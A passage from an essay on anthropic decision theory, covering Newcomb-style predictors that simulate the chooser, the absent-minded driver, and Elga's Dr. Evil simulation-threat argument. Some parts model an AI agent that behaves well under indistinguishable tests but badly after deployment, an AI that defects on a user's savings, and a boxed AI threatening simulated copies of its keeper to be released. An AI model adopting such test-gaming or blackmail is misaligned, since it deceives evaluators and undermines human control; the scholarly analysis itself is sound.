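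In these games, each extra waking brings an extra payment, while in the predictor problem, extra simulations share their influence over a single prize. But both are additive, so Conitzer's result about thirders who follow CDT applies to both.

EDT with halfing can also go wrong when copies with different evidence choose alike. Conitzer's counterexample uses a three-sided coin. Beauty wakes once in one room after heads, once in a different room after tails, and once in each room if the coin lands on its edge. After heads or tails, pressing Left pays 3. After an edge, each press of Right pays 2. Before the toss, always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 2, and always pressing Right has one of 4/3. But in either room, a halfer thinks the coin landed on its edge with probability 1/2. Since the two rooms present the same problem, someone who follows EDT expects to press the same button in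 both. Beauty therefore calculates an expected payoff of 2 for Right (half of 4) and 1.5 for Left (half of 3), so she presses Right.

The red and green rooms have the same effect in the predictor problem. In the low-stakes case with p = 0.25, a halfer who follows EDT favours two-boxing by $250 before opening their eyes, which is correct. After they see a colour, their credence that the predictor simulates rises to 0.4. If they also expect a copy in the other room to choose as they do, one-boxing now seems better by 0.4 × $2,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $200. Seeing a colour therefore leads an evidential halfer away from the best plan here, although it led a causal halfer to the best plan when p was 0.4.

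*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers whether EDT with SIA counts anything twice. In an example it discusses from Paul Christiano, you think a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false, and then a calculator that is 99 per cent reliable tells you it is true. Many copies of you use such calculators, and you care about their total winnings. SIA gives odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true. The number of copies who see the same answer and bet as you do is also 99 times larger if the statement is true than if it is false. Under EDT, you multiply the two figures, so you would accept a bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks it is clear that you should bet as though the probability were 99 per cent.

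The essay replies that your evidence makes one world more likely and your choice separately tells you about more people in that world, so there is no principled reason to ignore either consideration. That is consistent if you care only about what is best given your present beliefs. But someone deciding in advance how to bet would reject the higher odds, and the essay agrees that such a person should commit to rejecting them if they can. Similarly, if the predictor might run a trillion simulations, someone who follows EDT with SIA would commit in advance to taking both boxes, but would take only one if they had made no commitment.

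One published game seems to count against CDT with SIA. It comes from the philosopher James Shaw, and Conitzer analyses it. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, there is a single payment for all four days:

- If she presses the same button every day, she gets $100 for Left and $200 for Right.
- If she presses different buttons, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right.

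Always pressing Left earns $250 on average, and always pressing Right earns $200. Beauty can't randomise, and she is convinced that she presses the same button on all her other wakings. For a thirder who follows CDT, pressing Right on this waking is worth $20 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses on the others. So she always presses Right and earns less on average than if she always pressed Left. A halfer gives heads more weight and presses Left.

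This doesn't contradict the theorem about SIA, which requires that Beauty can randomise. If she can, the best plan is to press Right about 9 per cent of the time, which is worth about $252 and is stable under CDT with SIA. But always pressing Right is also stable, so a thirder might still end up with $200. Conitzer attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating with your other selves, and shows that the difficulty can arise even when Beauty knows exactly how many times she will wake and nobody disputes her credences.

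## Several simulations and more than one stable choice

In Shaw's game, Beauty could follow CDT with undisputed credences and still settle on the worse button. The same can happen when a predictor runs several simulations and combines their choices. Neal works through a case where the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice.

### A majority of three

Running several simulations is useful only if they can differ. A predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly might fill in the missing details at random, and several runs with different details would then predict the choice better than one. Neal sets aside differences caused by one copy getting distracted, and considers only copies that randomise on purpose.

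Suppose that the real person and the three simulations each take one box with probability x, independently of one another. Exactly two simulations take one box with probability 3x²(1 − x), and all three do with probability x³. The plan is therefore worth

V(x) = (3x² − 2x³)M + (1 − x)T.

When you choose, you are one of four people with the same evidence, so you are real with probability 1/4. If you are real, one-boxing costs you T. If you are simulated, your choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2x(1 − x). One-boxing then gains the real person M. CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

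(3/4) × 2x(1 − x)M − (1/4)T,

which is the slope of V(x) divided by four. At the usual stakes, it is zero when x(1 − x) = 1/6,000. This equation has two solutions, and Neal recommends the larger, x ≈ 0.99983. Someone who follows this policy takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times and expects eight cents more than someone who always takes one. The policy also corrects itself. If you considered one-boxing slightly more often, and expected your copies to do the same, CDT would favour two-boxing, and if you considered one-boxing slightly less often, it would favour one-boxing.

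The same formula has a less welcome consequence, which the table shows.

| Chance of taking one box (x) | Value judged in advance | CDT's gain from one-boxing | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | −$250 | Yes |
| 0.00017 | $999.92 | $0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | $500,500.00 | +$374,750 | No |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | −$250 | No |

Always taking both boxes is stable, although it is worth only $1,000. If you are certain that the other simulations will take both, you can't change the majority by yourself, so taking one box can only lose you the $1,000. Always defecting was stable for Dorothea for the same reason. Always taking one box is not stable, because if you are certain that the others will take one box, you still can't change the majority, and you do better by taking both.

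The smaller solution, near 0.00017, is the worst plan. Like Dorothea's worst plan, it is stable only because the slope is zero there. It is also a boundary, because taking one box is the better choice under CDT if you expect each of your copies to do so with a probability between the two solutions. At the usual stakes, you can therefore keep two-boxing under CDT only if you are extremely confident that your copies will two-box. In the low-stakes case, with M = $3,000 and T = $1,000, the boundary is much higher, about 6 per cent. The better stable policy in that case is to take one box 94 per cent of the time, which is worth about $3,029.

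This assumes that the copies' choices are independent. But because your copies reason as you do, you might be sure that they will all do the same thing without knowing what it is. The other two simulations would then never choose differently from each other, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes even if you were 99 per cent sure that the others would take one. CDT recommends one-boxing only if you have some credence that your copies are randomising. At the usual stakes, a credence above 1 in 1,500 that they are all tossing fair coins is enough.

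### Other ways to combine the simulations

Whether a bad policy can be stable depends on how the predictor combines the simulations' choices. Suppose it always runs n simulations and follows the choice of one picked at random. Your influence then doesn't depend on what the others do. One-boxing is better by (M − T)/(n + 1), as calculated earlier, so always one-boxing is the only stable policy.

Now suppose that the predictor fills the box only if all n simulations take one box. If you are simulated, your choice matters only if the other n − 1 all take one box, which has probability xⁿ⁻¹. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

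(nxⁿ⁻¹M − T)/(n + 1).

If you expect every copy to take one box, this is positive, so always taking one box is stable without randomising. But with two or more simulations, always taking both boxes is also stable, because no single copy can fill the box alone.

If the predictor follows the majority of a larger odd number of simulations, always taking both boxes remains stable and always taking one remains unstable. The best plan also involves more randomising. The next table compares unanimity with majority voting at the usual stakes. The boundary is the value of x above which CDT favours one-boxing.

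| Simulations (n) | Boundary under unanimity | Boundary under majority | Best x under majority | Gain over always taking one box, under majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.00017 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.95 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 | $287 |

With 101 simulations and a majority vote, the best plan is to take both boxes about 30 per cent of the time. Most of the simulations will almost certainly still take one box, and the real person collects an extra $1,000 whenever they take both.

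Suppose a causal reasoner starts undecided, with x = 1/2, and adjusts x in whichever direction CDT favours, assuming that its copies do the same. Under majority voting, it always reaches the better policy. Under unanimity, it does so only with 14 or fewer simulations. With 15 or more, the boundary is above 1/2, so the reasoner drifts to two-boxing.

If you are sure that the copies will all act alike, CDT recommends one box more readily under unanimity than under majority voting. With three simulations and a unanimity rule, it does so if your credence that the others will all take one box is above 1 in 3,000. Under majority voting, as we saw, no such credence is high enough.

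*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* studies a rule closely related to the unanimity rule. A tester runs an AI agent in simulations that the agent can't tell from real use, and deploys it only if it behaves well in every one. In one example, behaving badly after deployment is worth 10 to the agent and behaving well is worth 1. The tester simulates with probability 4/5, and at most twice. If a second test follows the first with the same probability, always behaving badly is stable and worth 2 to the agent. The agent's best plan, behaving well about 55 per cent of the time, is also stable and is worth 2.43. Gradual improvement leads to this better plan from any starting policy that behaves well more than 2 per cent of the time, so an agent that starts from a random policy will usually find it.

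This fits the paper's experiments, which ran several of these gradual algorithms from 12 random starting policies each. In the simulation problems where the best value was known, the algorithms typically reached it. But *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* also constructs problems in which nearly every starting point leads to a policy that is almost worthless compared with the best. In these problems, as under unanimity with many simulations, small increases in x stop improving the result unless x is already high.

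### Why no belief rule removes the bad policy

The number of simulations in Neal's case is known, so SIA and SSA agree that you are simulated with probability 3/4. Changing this credence wouldn't make one-boxing better under CDT if you are certain that your copies will take both boxes. Taking only one box would then make no difference if you are simulated and cost you $1,000 if you are real, so two-boxing is better unless you are certain that you are simulated.

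The belief rule still matters when the number of simulations is uncertain. Suppose that in the low-stakes case the predictor runs three simulations with probability 0.4 and follows the majority, and otherwise runs none and tosses a coin. The best plan is to take one box with probability 5/6, which is worth about $278 more than always taking both. With SIA, this plan is stable for a causal reasoner, but so is always taking both boxes, and SIA doesn't select between them. With SSA, the extra weight on the world without simulations makes two-boxing better under CDT at every value of x, so always taking both is the only stable policy.

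### The driver who always takes the first exit

Jessica Taylor described this gap in 2016 as the difference between local and global optimality. A policy is locally optimal if every act it might produce is a best choice under CDT with SIA. It is globally optimal if no other policy is worth more when judged in advance. A policy can be locally optimal without being globally optimal, for the same reason that a team can be stuck with a poor arrangement that no member can improve alone.

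Abram Demski's essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* builds on Taylor's work. Under UDT, or updateless decision theory, you should carry out the best advance plan. Wei Dai objected in a comment that the essay understated how implausible CDT with SIA can be, and offered a variant of the absent-minded driver. Taking the first exit pays 1, taking the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2, so you should obviously drive on every time. But if you expect to exit whenever you reach a junction, you are certain that you are at the first one. If you drove on, you would exit at the second and get nothing, so under CDT you should exit now.

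If you drive on with probability x at each junction, the plan is worth

(1 − x) + 2x².

A plan has exactly this value when a predictor requires two simulations to agree, with a prize of 2 and a sure sum of 1. Always exiting and always driving on are both stable, and the boundary between them is at x = 1/4. SIA and SSA agree that a driver who always exits must be at the first junction, so the belief rule doesn't cause the problem here either.

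Wei Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy". Each step follows if you will exit at the next junction. But it is odd to drive on here while still expecting to exit there, a one-off change of mind that troubled Piccione and Rubinstein. CDT allows that expectation but gives you no reason to hold it.

### Choosing the best stable policy

When every copy wants the same thing, it seems reasonable to find all the stable policies and follow the best one, but measuring which is best requires care.

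*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example that shows why. Three exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past all of them pays 2. The best plan is to always exit, which is worth 7. Driving on with probability 1/2 at each exit is also stable, but it is worth only 6.5 in advance.

dadadarren (2021) points out in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* that the order is reversed once you are at a junction. If you are following the half-and-half policy, SIA gives you credences of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in being at the first, second and third junctions, and the trip seems to be worth 50/7, or about 7.14. If you always exit, you know you are at the first junction, and the trip is worth 7. A driver who chose the stable policy that looked best at a junction would therefore lose half a unit on average.

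dadadarren concludes that probabilities about which junction you are at are invalid. A commenter, JBlack, gives a less drastic diagnosis, which is that the figure of 50/7 averages over decisions instead of trips. The original driver's trip seemed to be worth 8/5 at a junction for the same reason. SIA's credences are therefore the wrong ones for ranking whole policies. SSA would value the half-and-half policy at 6.5, as it should. Neal's predictor doesn't set this trap, because there are always four choosers and they all care about the same payout.

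Even with the right ranking, CDT doesn't tell you to expect your copies to follow the best policy. According to dadadarren, Aumann and colleagues hold that a player can't choose which of several stable policies everyone will follow, and that something outside the calculation has to settle it, such as custom or an earlier plan. dadadarren finds this unconvincing, because even separate people might well all pick the stable policy with the highest payoff. That is a good point about exact copies with shared goals, who can all work out which policy is best. But it relies on an assumption about how your copies will reason that doesn't follow from CDT.

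### Settling on a policy in advance

Aumann and colleagues give a simpler answer for the driver, who can choose a plan before setting out. The best plan is always stable, so a driver who chooses it and expects to follow it at every junction has no reason to depart from it.

The same answer works for someone who thinks about the problem before the predictor scans them. They can decide to take one box with probability 0.99983, and every copy will remember the decision. CDT will still endorse this plan when they choose, so they don't need to bind themselves to it, as a causal reasoner would if the predictor simulated nobody. Remembering the plan gives each copy the missing reason to expect the others to follow it.

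A plan to randomise is less secure than a plan that always chooses the same act, because CDT ranks the two acts equally and so gives you no reason to use the planned probability. Neal requires only that you not regret the result, whichever act the randomising selects. Unanimity avoids this difficulty, because a copy who expects the others to take one box strictly prefers to do the same.

Planning ahead doesn't help someone who first hears about the boxes when they are already in the room, since they may be a simulation by then. In an earlier post, *the absent minded driver*, Wei Dai asked why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each junction and carry it out. This needs no memory of a plan, and exact copies would all get the same answer. Dai suggests that Aumann, Hart and Perry may have passed over this solution because it ignores the probability of being at the first junction,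 which intuitively ought to matter. For a causal reasoner, ignoring it is a real drawback. If you follow the best plan simply because it is best, your beliefs about which copy you are no longer affect your choice, though they can still explain why you would not regret it.

### Whether CDT lacks a way to coordinate

The remaining reply is to accept that CDT cannot coordinate its own copies. Demski took this view in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, writing that updateless decision theory can coordinate with itself in a way that CDT with SIA cannot. The essay still treated CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and a basic version of updateless decision theory as equivalent. Wei Dai replied that they differ in how well they coordinate. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even copies that observe the same thing. EDT with SSA can coordinate those copies, but not copies that observe different things. Updateless decision theory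 can probably coordinate those too. Demski agreed and added a correction to the essay.

Neal's predictor is a case where EDT does better, because all four choosers have the same evidence. EDT then endorses only the best plans, which *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also notes for problems with one kind of choice. If your choice of x is evidence that the other copies use the same x, EDT selects x = 0.99983. Always taking both boxes is then unstable, because a higher x would be evidence that the others were cooperating too.

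Neal says that EDT and CDT give the same evaluation here, but he is comparing the two results of the randomising once x is fixed. He assumes that your copies' choices depend on your x and not on how your own randomising turns out. Your act is then no evidence about theirs, so the two theories evaluate it the same way and differ only about how to choose x.

A causal reasoner can reach the same answer as EDT by expecting all the copies to choose the best stable policy, or by planning ahead. This is enough for it to cooperate in Neal's case. But it then cooperates because of what it expects its copies to do, and that expectation does not come from CDT or SIA.

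## Simulations run to buy or extort cooperation

In the cases so far, simulations affected the real person's payout but received nothing themselves. Someone who can run copies of you could also reward or punish those copies. If you might be a copy, you have a selfish reason to do what the simulator wants, and the more copies there are, the more likely you are to be one.

### Dr. Evil's letter

The standard example comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable base on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. A group called the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so the duplicate is reading the same letter. The group will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders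 within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender even if he doesn't care what happens to duplicates, because he can no longer be sure he isn't one. He should think it equally likely that he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and surrendering avoids the risk of torture.

Let c be what you lose by surrendering if you are real, and r what you gain by surrendering if you are a copy. With one copy that certainly exists, SIA and SSA both give a credence of 1/2 that you are the copy, so CDT recommends surrender if r exceeds c. EDT recommends the same, because although your choice may be evidence of what the other man will do, you care only about yourself. The letter would fail only against someone who didn't mind being tortured. If Dr. Evil cared only about destroying the Earth, the duplicate's fate wouldn't matter to him even if he were the duplicate.

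### Whether the copies deserve equal credence

Elga's indifference principle covers people in the same possible world whose situations feel exactly alike. It requires each of them to think it equally likely that they are any one of the group. The principle doesn't apply across different possible worlds, so it doesn't imply that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person.

Elga argues for it with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al should give heads a credence of 10 per cent, and Elga claims that this should not change if he learns either of two things:

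- He is Al. It follows that "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".
- Either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. It follows that "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and a little algebra shows that the two heads possibilities are too.

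The second claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so their credence in heads should still be 10 per cent. If they trusted their memories of being Al, they would be certain that the coin had landed heads, and they would be wrong nine times out of ten.

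Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this step is circular. If your credence that you are Al is *a* before you take account of who woke up, then your credence in heads on waking is 0.1*a*/[0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)], which is 10 per cent only if *a* is 1/2. Elga could answer that SIA and SSA both give 10 per cent here, since exactly one person wakes however the coin lands. But both rules already treat the copies equally, so this answer won't persuade someone who doubts that the copies should be treated equally.

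Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) is the main reply to Elga. Weatherson agrees that you should treat the copies alike but denies that each therefore deserves a precise credence. A roulette player has good reason to give each number a probability of 1/37, but someone who has no idea which copy they are lacks such a reason and could have a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, for being either one.

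In one of Weatherson's examples, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. At first, she should give each result a probability of 1/6. Then she learns that Mack has won. "The die landed on 2" is now true only if horse 2 won the race, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, when only one person wakes, "the coin landed heads" is true only if that person is Al, so a precise credence can become vague.

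This objection doesn't help Dr. Evil much. If torture is ten times as bad for him as surrender, CDT recommends surrender whenever his credence that he is the duplicate exceeds 1/11, so it recommends surrender at every credence between 0.2 and 0.8. He could resist only if his range of credences extended below 1/11. Weatherson allows a range from 0 to 1, but then CDT recommends neither surrendering nor holding out.

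Weatherson also notes that some philosophers identify a person's evidence with what that person knows. On this view, the real Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, while the duplicate only believes it. The real Dr. Evil could then ignore the letter. But the duplicate would feel just as sure and would suffer for ignoring it.

### How many copies it takes

The letter is unusual because Dr. Evil is certain that the duplicate exists. Suppose instead that a simulator runs n copies of you with probability p and otherwise runs none. You and any copies get the same message. If you are real, you lose c by cooperating. If you are a copy, you gain r, because the simulator rewards you or doesn't punish you. Each of you cares only about your own payoff.

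Under SIA, the copies have a total weight of pn and the real person has a weight of 1. CDT therefore recommends cooperating if

pnr > c.

Under SSA, let the reference class be everyone who gets the message. The copies have a total weight of pn/(n + 1), and the real person has a weight of p/(n + 1) + (1 − p). Multiplying both by n + 1, we find that CDT recommends cooperating if

pnr > [1 + n(1 − p)]c.

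When n is large, both sides grow in proportion to it, so even an unlimited number of copies is not enough unless pr exceeds (1 − p)c.

Let c = $1,000, r = $100 and p = 0.001. With SIA, a causal reasoner cooperates if the simulator threatens to run more than 10,000 copies. With SSA, no number of copies is enough, because p would have to exceed 10/11 (about 91 per cent). Elga's indifference principle is compatible with either result. But Elga is a thirder, and someone who generalises that position to SIA will give in to threats that are almost certainly empty.

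SSA gives much less protection against severe punishments. If p is 0.001 and there is at most one copy, a causal reasoner with SSA cooperates once r exceeds $1,999,000. With unlimited copies, the threshold is still $999,000. Under SSA, the simulator can therefore influence the reasoner far more by making the punishment worse than by running more copies.

SSA's protection also depends on the reference class. If the class includes about 10,000 outsiders who never get the message, the simulator can succeed even at p = 0.001 by running enough copies. A wide class helped a causal reasoner win the predictor's prize, but here it makes them easier to exploit. The narrowest class is no safer, because the simulator could print a different random number on each message, including the real person's. This would raise q to the SIA value, as the red and green rooms did. The same trick works on someone who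 uses FNC.

EDT's recommendation changes if each copy cares about everyone's total payoff. At the same stakes, EDT with SSA then recommends cooperating when there are more than 10,000 copies, as CDT with SIA does. EDT with SIA counts the copies twice, so it recommends cooperating when there are at least 105. In this example, then, SSA prevents large numbers of copies from changing a person's decision only if the person follows CDT or is selfish.

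### Copies made in self-defence

Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it meant that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have prepared by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the letter, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could have made thousands of brains that would suffer if they didn't surrender, Dr. Evil could have made millions, and so on.

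A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga answers that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

Under SIA, defensive copies work as Elga describes. Suppose you make 100 of them, and each would lose $100 by cooperating. The total cost of cooperating rises from $1,000 to $11,000, so the simulator needs more than 110 expected copies instead of more than ten, one more for each defensive copy.

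Under SSA, defensive copies can backfire. If p is 0.8 and there are no defensive copies, a causal reasoner refuses to cooperate however many copies the simulator runs. But if the reasoner makes 99 defensive copies, 188 hostile copies are enough to make the reasoner cooperate. This is because, if the simulator runs nothing, a reasoner who has made defensive copies is probably one of them, with only $100 to lose, whereas a reasoner who has made none is certainly the real person, with $1,000 to lose. The defensive copies would need to face a larger penalty to be useful.

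Weatherson points out that Dr. Evil has a much easier way to avoid the intended conclusion of Elga's principle if we read it literally. The principle compares only fully specified situations, which include every fact about the world. Suppose someone tells Dr. Evil about a new element whose half-life could be any number between one and two nanoseconds. Each exact value has a probability of zero, so every fully specified situation does too. Dr. Evil could then give equal credence to all such situations and still be certain that he was on the moon. To prevent this, Weatherson suggests extending the principle to general descriptions such as "I am the duplicate".

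### What the simulator has to spend

Suppose each copy costs the simulator money to run. Both conditions for cooperation require the expected number of copies, pn, to exceed c/r, which is ten at the stakes above. Under SIA that is enough, but under SSA the simulator usually needs a higher expected number.

| Chance that the simulator runs any copies (p) | Under SIA, n must exceed | Under SSA, n must exceed | Expected copies needed under SSA |
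|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1,000 | 910 |
| 50% | 20 | No number is enough | – |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | No number is enough | – |

To influence a causal reasoner who uses SIA, a simulator can therefore commit to a small chance of running a huge batch of copies. With p = 0.001, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of running no copies. On average, they still run slightly more than ten, about as many as they would need if they ran copies every time, and someone who made the same threat to thousands of people would eventually have to run a batch. But this method suits a simulator who plans to do this only once. If the causal reasoner uses SSA, the simulator has to be almost certain to run the copies.

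A threat costs the simulator less than an offer, because if everyone gives in, it punishes nobody and pays only for the computing. Suppose your cooperation is worth $1,000 to the simulator and costs you the same amount. Under SIA, slightly more than ten expected copies are enough to make you cooperate, so the threat makes a profit if each copy costs less than about $100 to run. With an offer, the simulator must also give each copy a reward worth $100 to it. If this costs $100, the simulator would do better to pay the real person directly. Buying cooperation through copies makes sense only if simulated rewards cost much less to produce than they are worth to the copies.

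The larger problem for the simulator is credibility. By the time you read the message, running the copies can no longer affect what you do, so a simulator who cares only about the result would send the message without paying to run them. Elga avoids this by stipulating that the Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone. If the simulator has no binding commitment or reputation to protect, your credence that the copies exist should be very low. This protects a causal reasoner who uses SSA, unless the punishment is enormous. With SIA, even a small chance that the simulator is sincere can matter if n is large.

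Work on Newcomb's problem usually treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) instead study simulators who choose whether to run each simulation, given its cost. These simulators want information, and they neither reward nor punish the copies. If a simulation costs more than the information could ever be worth, they never run one.

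In the main example, Alice can let an AI system made by a company called Bobble manage her savings. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the system before deciding whether to trust it. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, Bobble has the system defect 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking. A 7 per cent chance of defection is just enough to make simulating worth its price, and a 5/6 chance of being simulated is just enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

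In this equilibrium, Alice doesn't simulate less often as the price rises toward $20,000. Her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so it stays at 5/6, and the system defects more often instead. Above $20,000, she does better to keep her money in the bank, and the rate drops to zero. A higher price is therefore not always a reason to think simulation less likely.

### Threats with no upper limit

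If a threat doesn't work, the simulator can threaten to run more copies. Under SIA, this helps whenever your credence that they will really run n copies falls more slowly than 1/n. For example, if your credence is 0.01/√n, you think there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that they will run a million copies, but the expected number of copies is ten, so any larger threat will succeed. The expected number grows without limit as the simulator threatens to run more copies. But if your credence is 1/n, the expected number is always one, and the threat never succeeds at these stakes.

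The natural reply is that your credence in a threat to run n copies should fall at least as fast as 1/n, because a million copies cost a million times as much as one, while writing a larger number in a letter costs nothing. If you know that the simulator has $1,000,000 and that each copy costs $1, you can ignore any threat of more than a million copies. By Elga's reasoning about memory, you can use this evidence even if you are a copy, because a copy can trust what it remembers about computing costs in the original's world if the simulator copied the memories accurately.

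The reply works against most actual threats, but it doesn't remove the problem. You can't be certain about the simulator's budget or how cheap simulation could become. If your credence that the simulator can carry out the threat falls more slowly than the threatened number of simulations grows, SIA still leads a causal reasoner to give in. SIA doesn't rule out such credences.

Weatherson describes a case in which the expected number of copies is infinite even though the rules are completely known. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates and rolls again. If it lands on 6 this time, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he lets them go and makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each round has a 5/6 chance of leading to another with twice as many people, so the expected number of people grows by a factor of 5/3 each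 round.

Someone in this position can estimate their chance of being tortured in two ways. Dr. Evil will torture them if the next roll is a 6, which has a probability of 1/6. But he always tortures everyone in the last round, and they make up more than half of all the people he ever threatens: one out of one if there is one round, two out of three if there are two, and four out of seven if there are three. This suggests a probability above 1/2.

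Weatherson uses the case against Elga's indifference principle, but SIA and SSA also have problems with it. Under SIA, the weights add up to infinity, so you can't turn them into probabilities. If Dr. Evil promises to stop after a fixed number of rounds and release everyone who is left, SIA gives a probability of torture of exactly 1/6, however large that number is. SSA works without a limit and gives about 0.62. But if you then learn that you are the original Odysseus, SSA makes you about 69 per cent confident that a fair die will land on 6. A halfer in the Sleeping Beauty problem has the same difficulty on learning that it is Monday.

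### Whether it helps to be known for refusing

Another reply is that nobody has a reason to threaten a person who is known to refuse. This reply often comes up in online discussions of a thought experiment in which an AI confined to one computer tells its keeper that it is simulating a million copies of the keeper in the same situation. The AI says it will torture every copy that doesn't let it out. Many people answer that they would switch it off at once. An AI that could simulate them accurately would predict this, so it would have no reason to make the threat.

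Kovařík and colleagues' results support this reply when the simulator is free to respond to what it learns. In one of their games, Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right.

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses up | Row 0, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row chooses down | Row 2, Column 1 | Row 0, Column 0 |

If neither can see the other's choice, Column does better by choosing left whatever Row does. Row therefore chooses down and gets 2, while Column gets 1. But if Row always simulates Column first, Column can choose right, knowing that Row will respond by choosing up, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. In effect, the simulation lets Column commit first. Kovařík and colleagues find the same effect in a standard game about threats, where the outcome that favours the simulator is no longer an equilibrium if simulating takes so few resources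 that the simulator always does it.

They assume, however, that the simulator always makes the best response to what it learns and never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. A simulator already committed to punishing anyone who refuses, whatever their policy, won't be deterred. If both sides can commit, whoever commits first may have the advantage.

A causal reasoner also has trouble using this reply. Before any simulator has studied them, they have an ordinary causal reason to adopt a binding policy of refusal, since this could prevent a threat. Once the message arrives, refusing can no longer prevent the threat. If the reasoner is real, the simulator has already decided whether to run the copies. If the reasoner is a copy, they already exist and can only avoid their own punishment. A reasoner who follows CDT gives no weight to the fact that people who refuse get fewer threats.

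There is an exception if the simulator uses a copy to find out whether you would refuse. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that being simulated for a prediction makes a decision theory's reasoning "more updateless", because you have to choose without knowing your place in the situation. For example, suppose that the simulator first sends the message to one test copy. If the test copy refuses, the simulator gives up. If it cooperates, the simulator runs n more copies, sends them and the real person the message, and punishes any of the n that refuse. Assume that everyone cares about the total payoff, and let x be the probability with which each of them cooperates. Judged in advance, the plan is worth

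−x[cx + nr(1 − x)].

The best plan is to always refuse, which is worth zero because the simulator never goes beyond the test. This plan is stable under CDT. If you expect every other copy to refuse, you must be the test copy, since the message would not have reached anyone else. Cooperating would then cause the simulator to run n copies and punish them all.

But always cooperating can be stable too. If you expect everyone else to cooperate, refusing saves the real person c when you are the test copy or the real person, but you lose r when you are one of the n punishable copies. With SIA, cooperating is therefore better if nr exceeds 2c, which at the usual stakes for this example requires more than 20 copies. With 100 copies, CDT recommends refusing only if you expect each of the others to cooperate less than about 56 per cent of the time. So a causal reasoner can resist the threat here only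 if it expects its other copies to resist too.

This argument for refusal fails if the copies are selfish, because the test copy gains nothing by protecting people who come after it. It also fails if the simulator judges you by your reputation, because then it runs no test copy that you could be.

For someone who cares about the copies, a policy of refusing everything would mean turning down some offers worth accepting. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator runs 20,000 copies and pays each one $100 for cooperating. If everyone cooperates, the copies gain $2,000 on average and the real person loses $1,000, which leaves the total $1,000 higher than if the simulator had made no offer. If the simulator instead threatens to take $100 from each copy that refuses, cooperating leaves the total $1,000 lower than if there had been no threat. Someone planning in advance would want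 to accept the offer, and to refuse the threat if a known policy of refusal would prevent it. At the moment of choice, CDT gives the same recommendation in both cases, because cooperating is worth $100 to a copy and costs the real person $1,000 either way.

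## Whether the best advance plan should decide between belief rules

Someone planning ahead would treat the simulator's offer and its threat differently, while a causal reasoner at the moment of choice would not. Most of the comparisons so far have used the best advance plan as their standard. This favours combining CDT with SIA, because the plan is then always stable, and EDT with SSA using the narrowest reference class. But a belief rule is meant for working out what is probably true, and it isn't obvious that a belief can be wrong because acting on it earns less than an earlier plan would have.

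### Bets that lose money whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time and that together are certain to lose money. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used one to argue that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out the bets:

- On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands tails.
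- Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a ticket that pays 20 if it landed heads.

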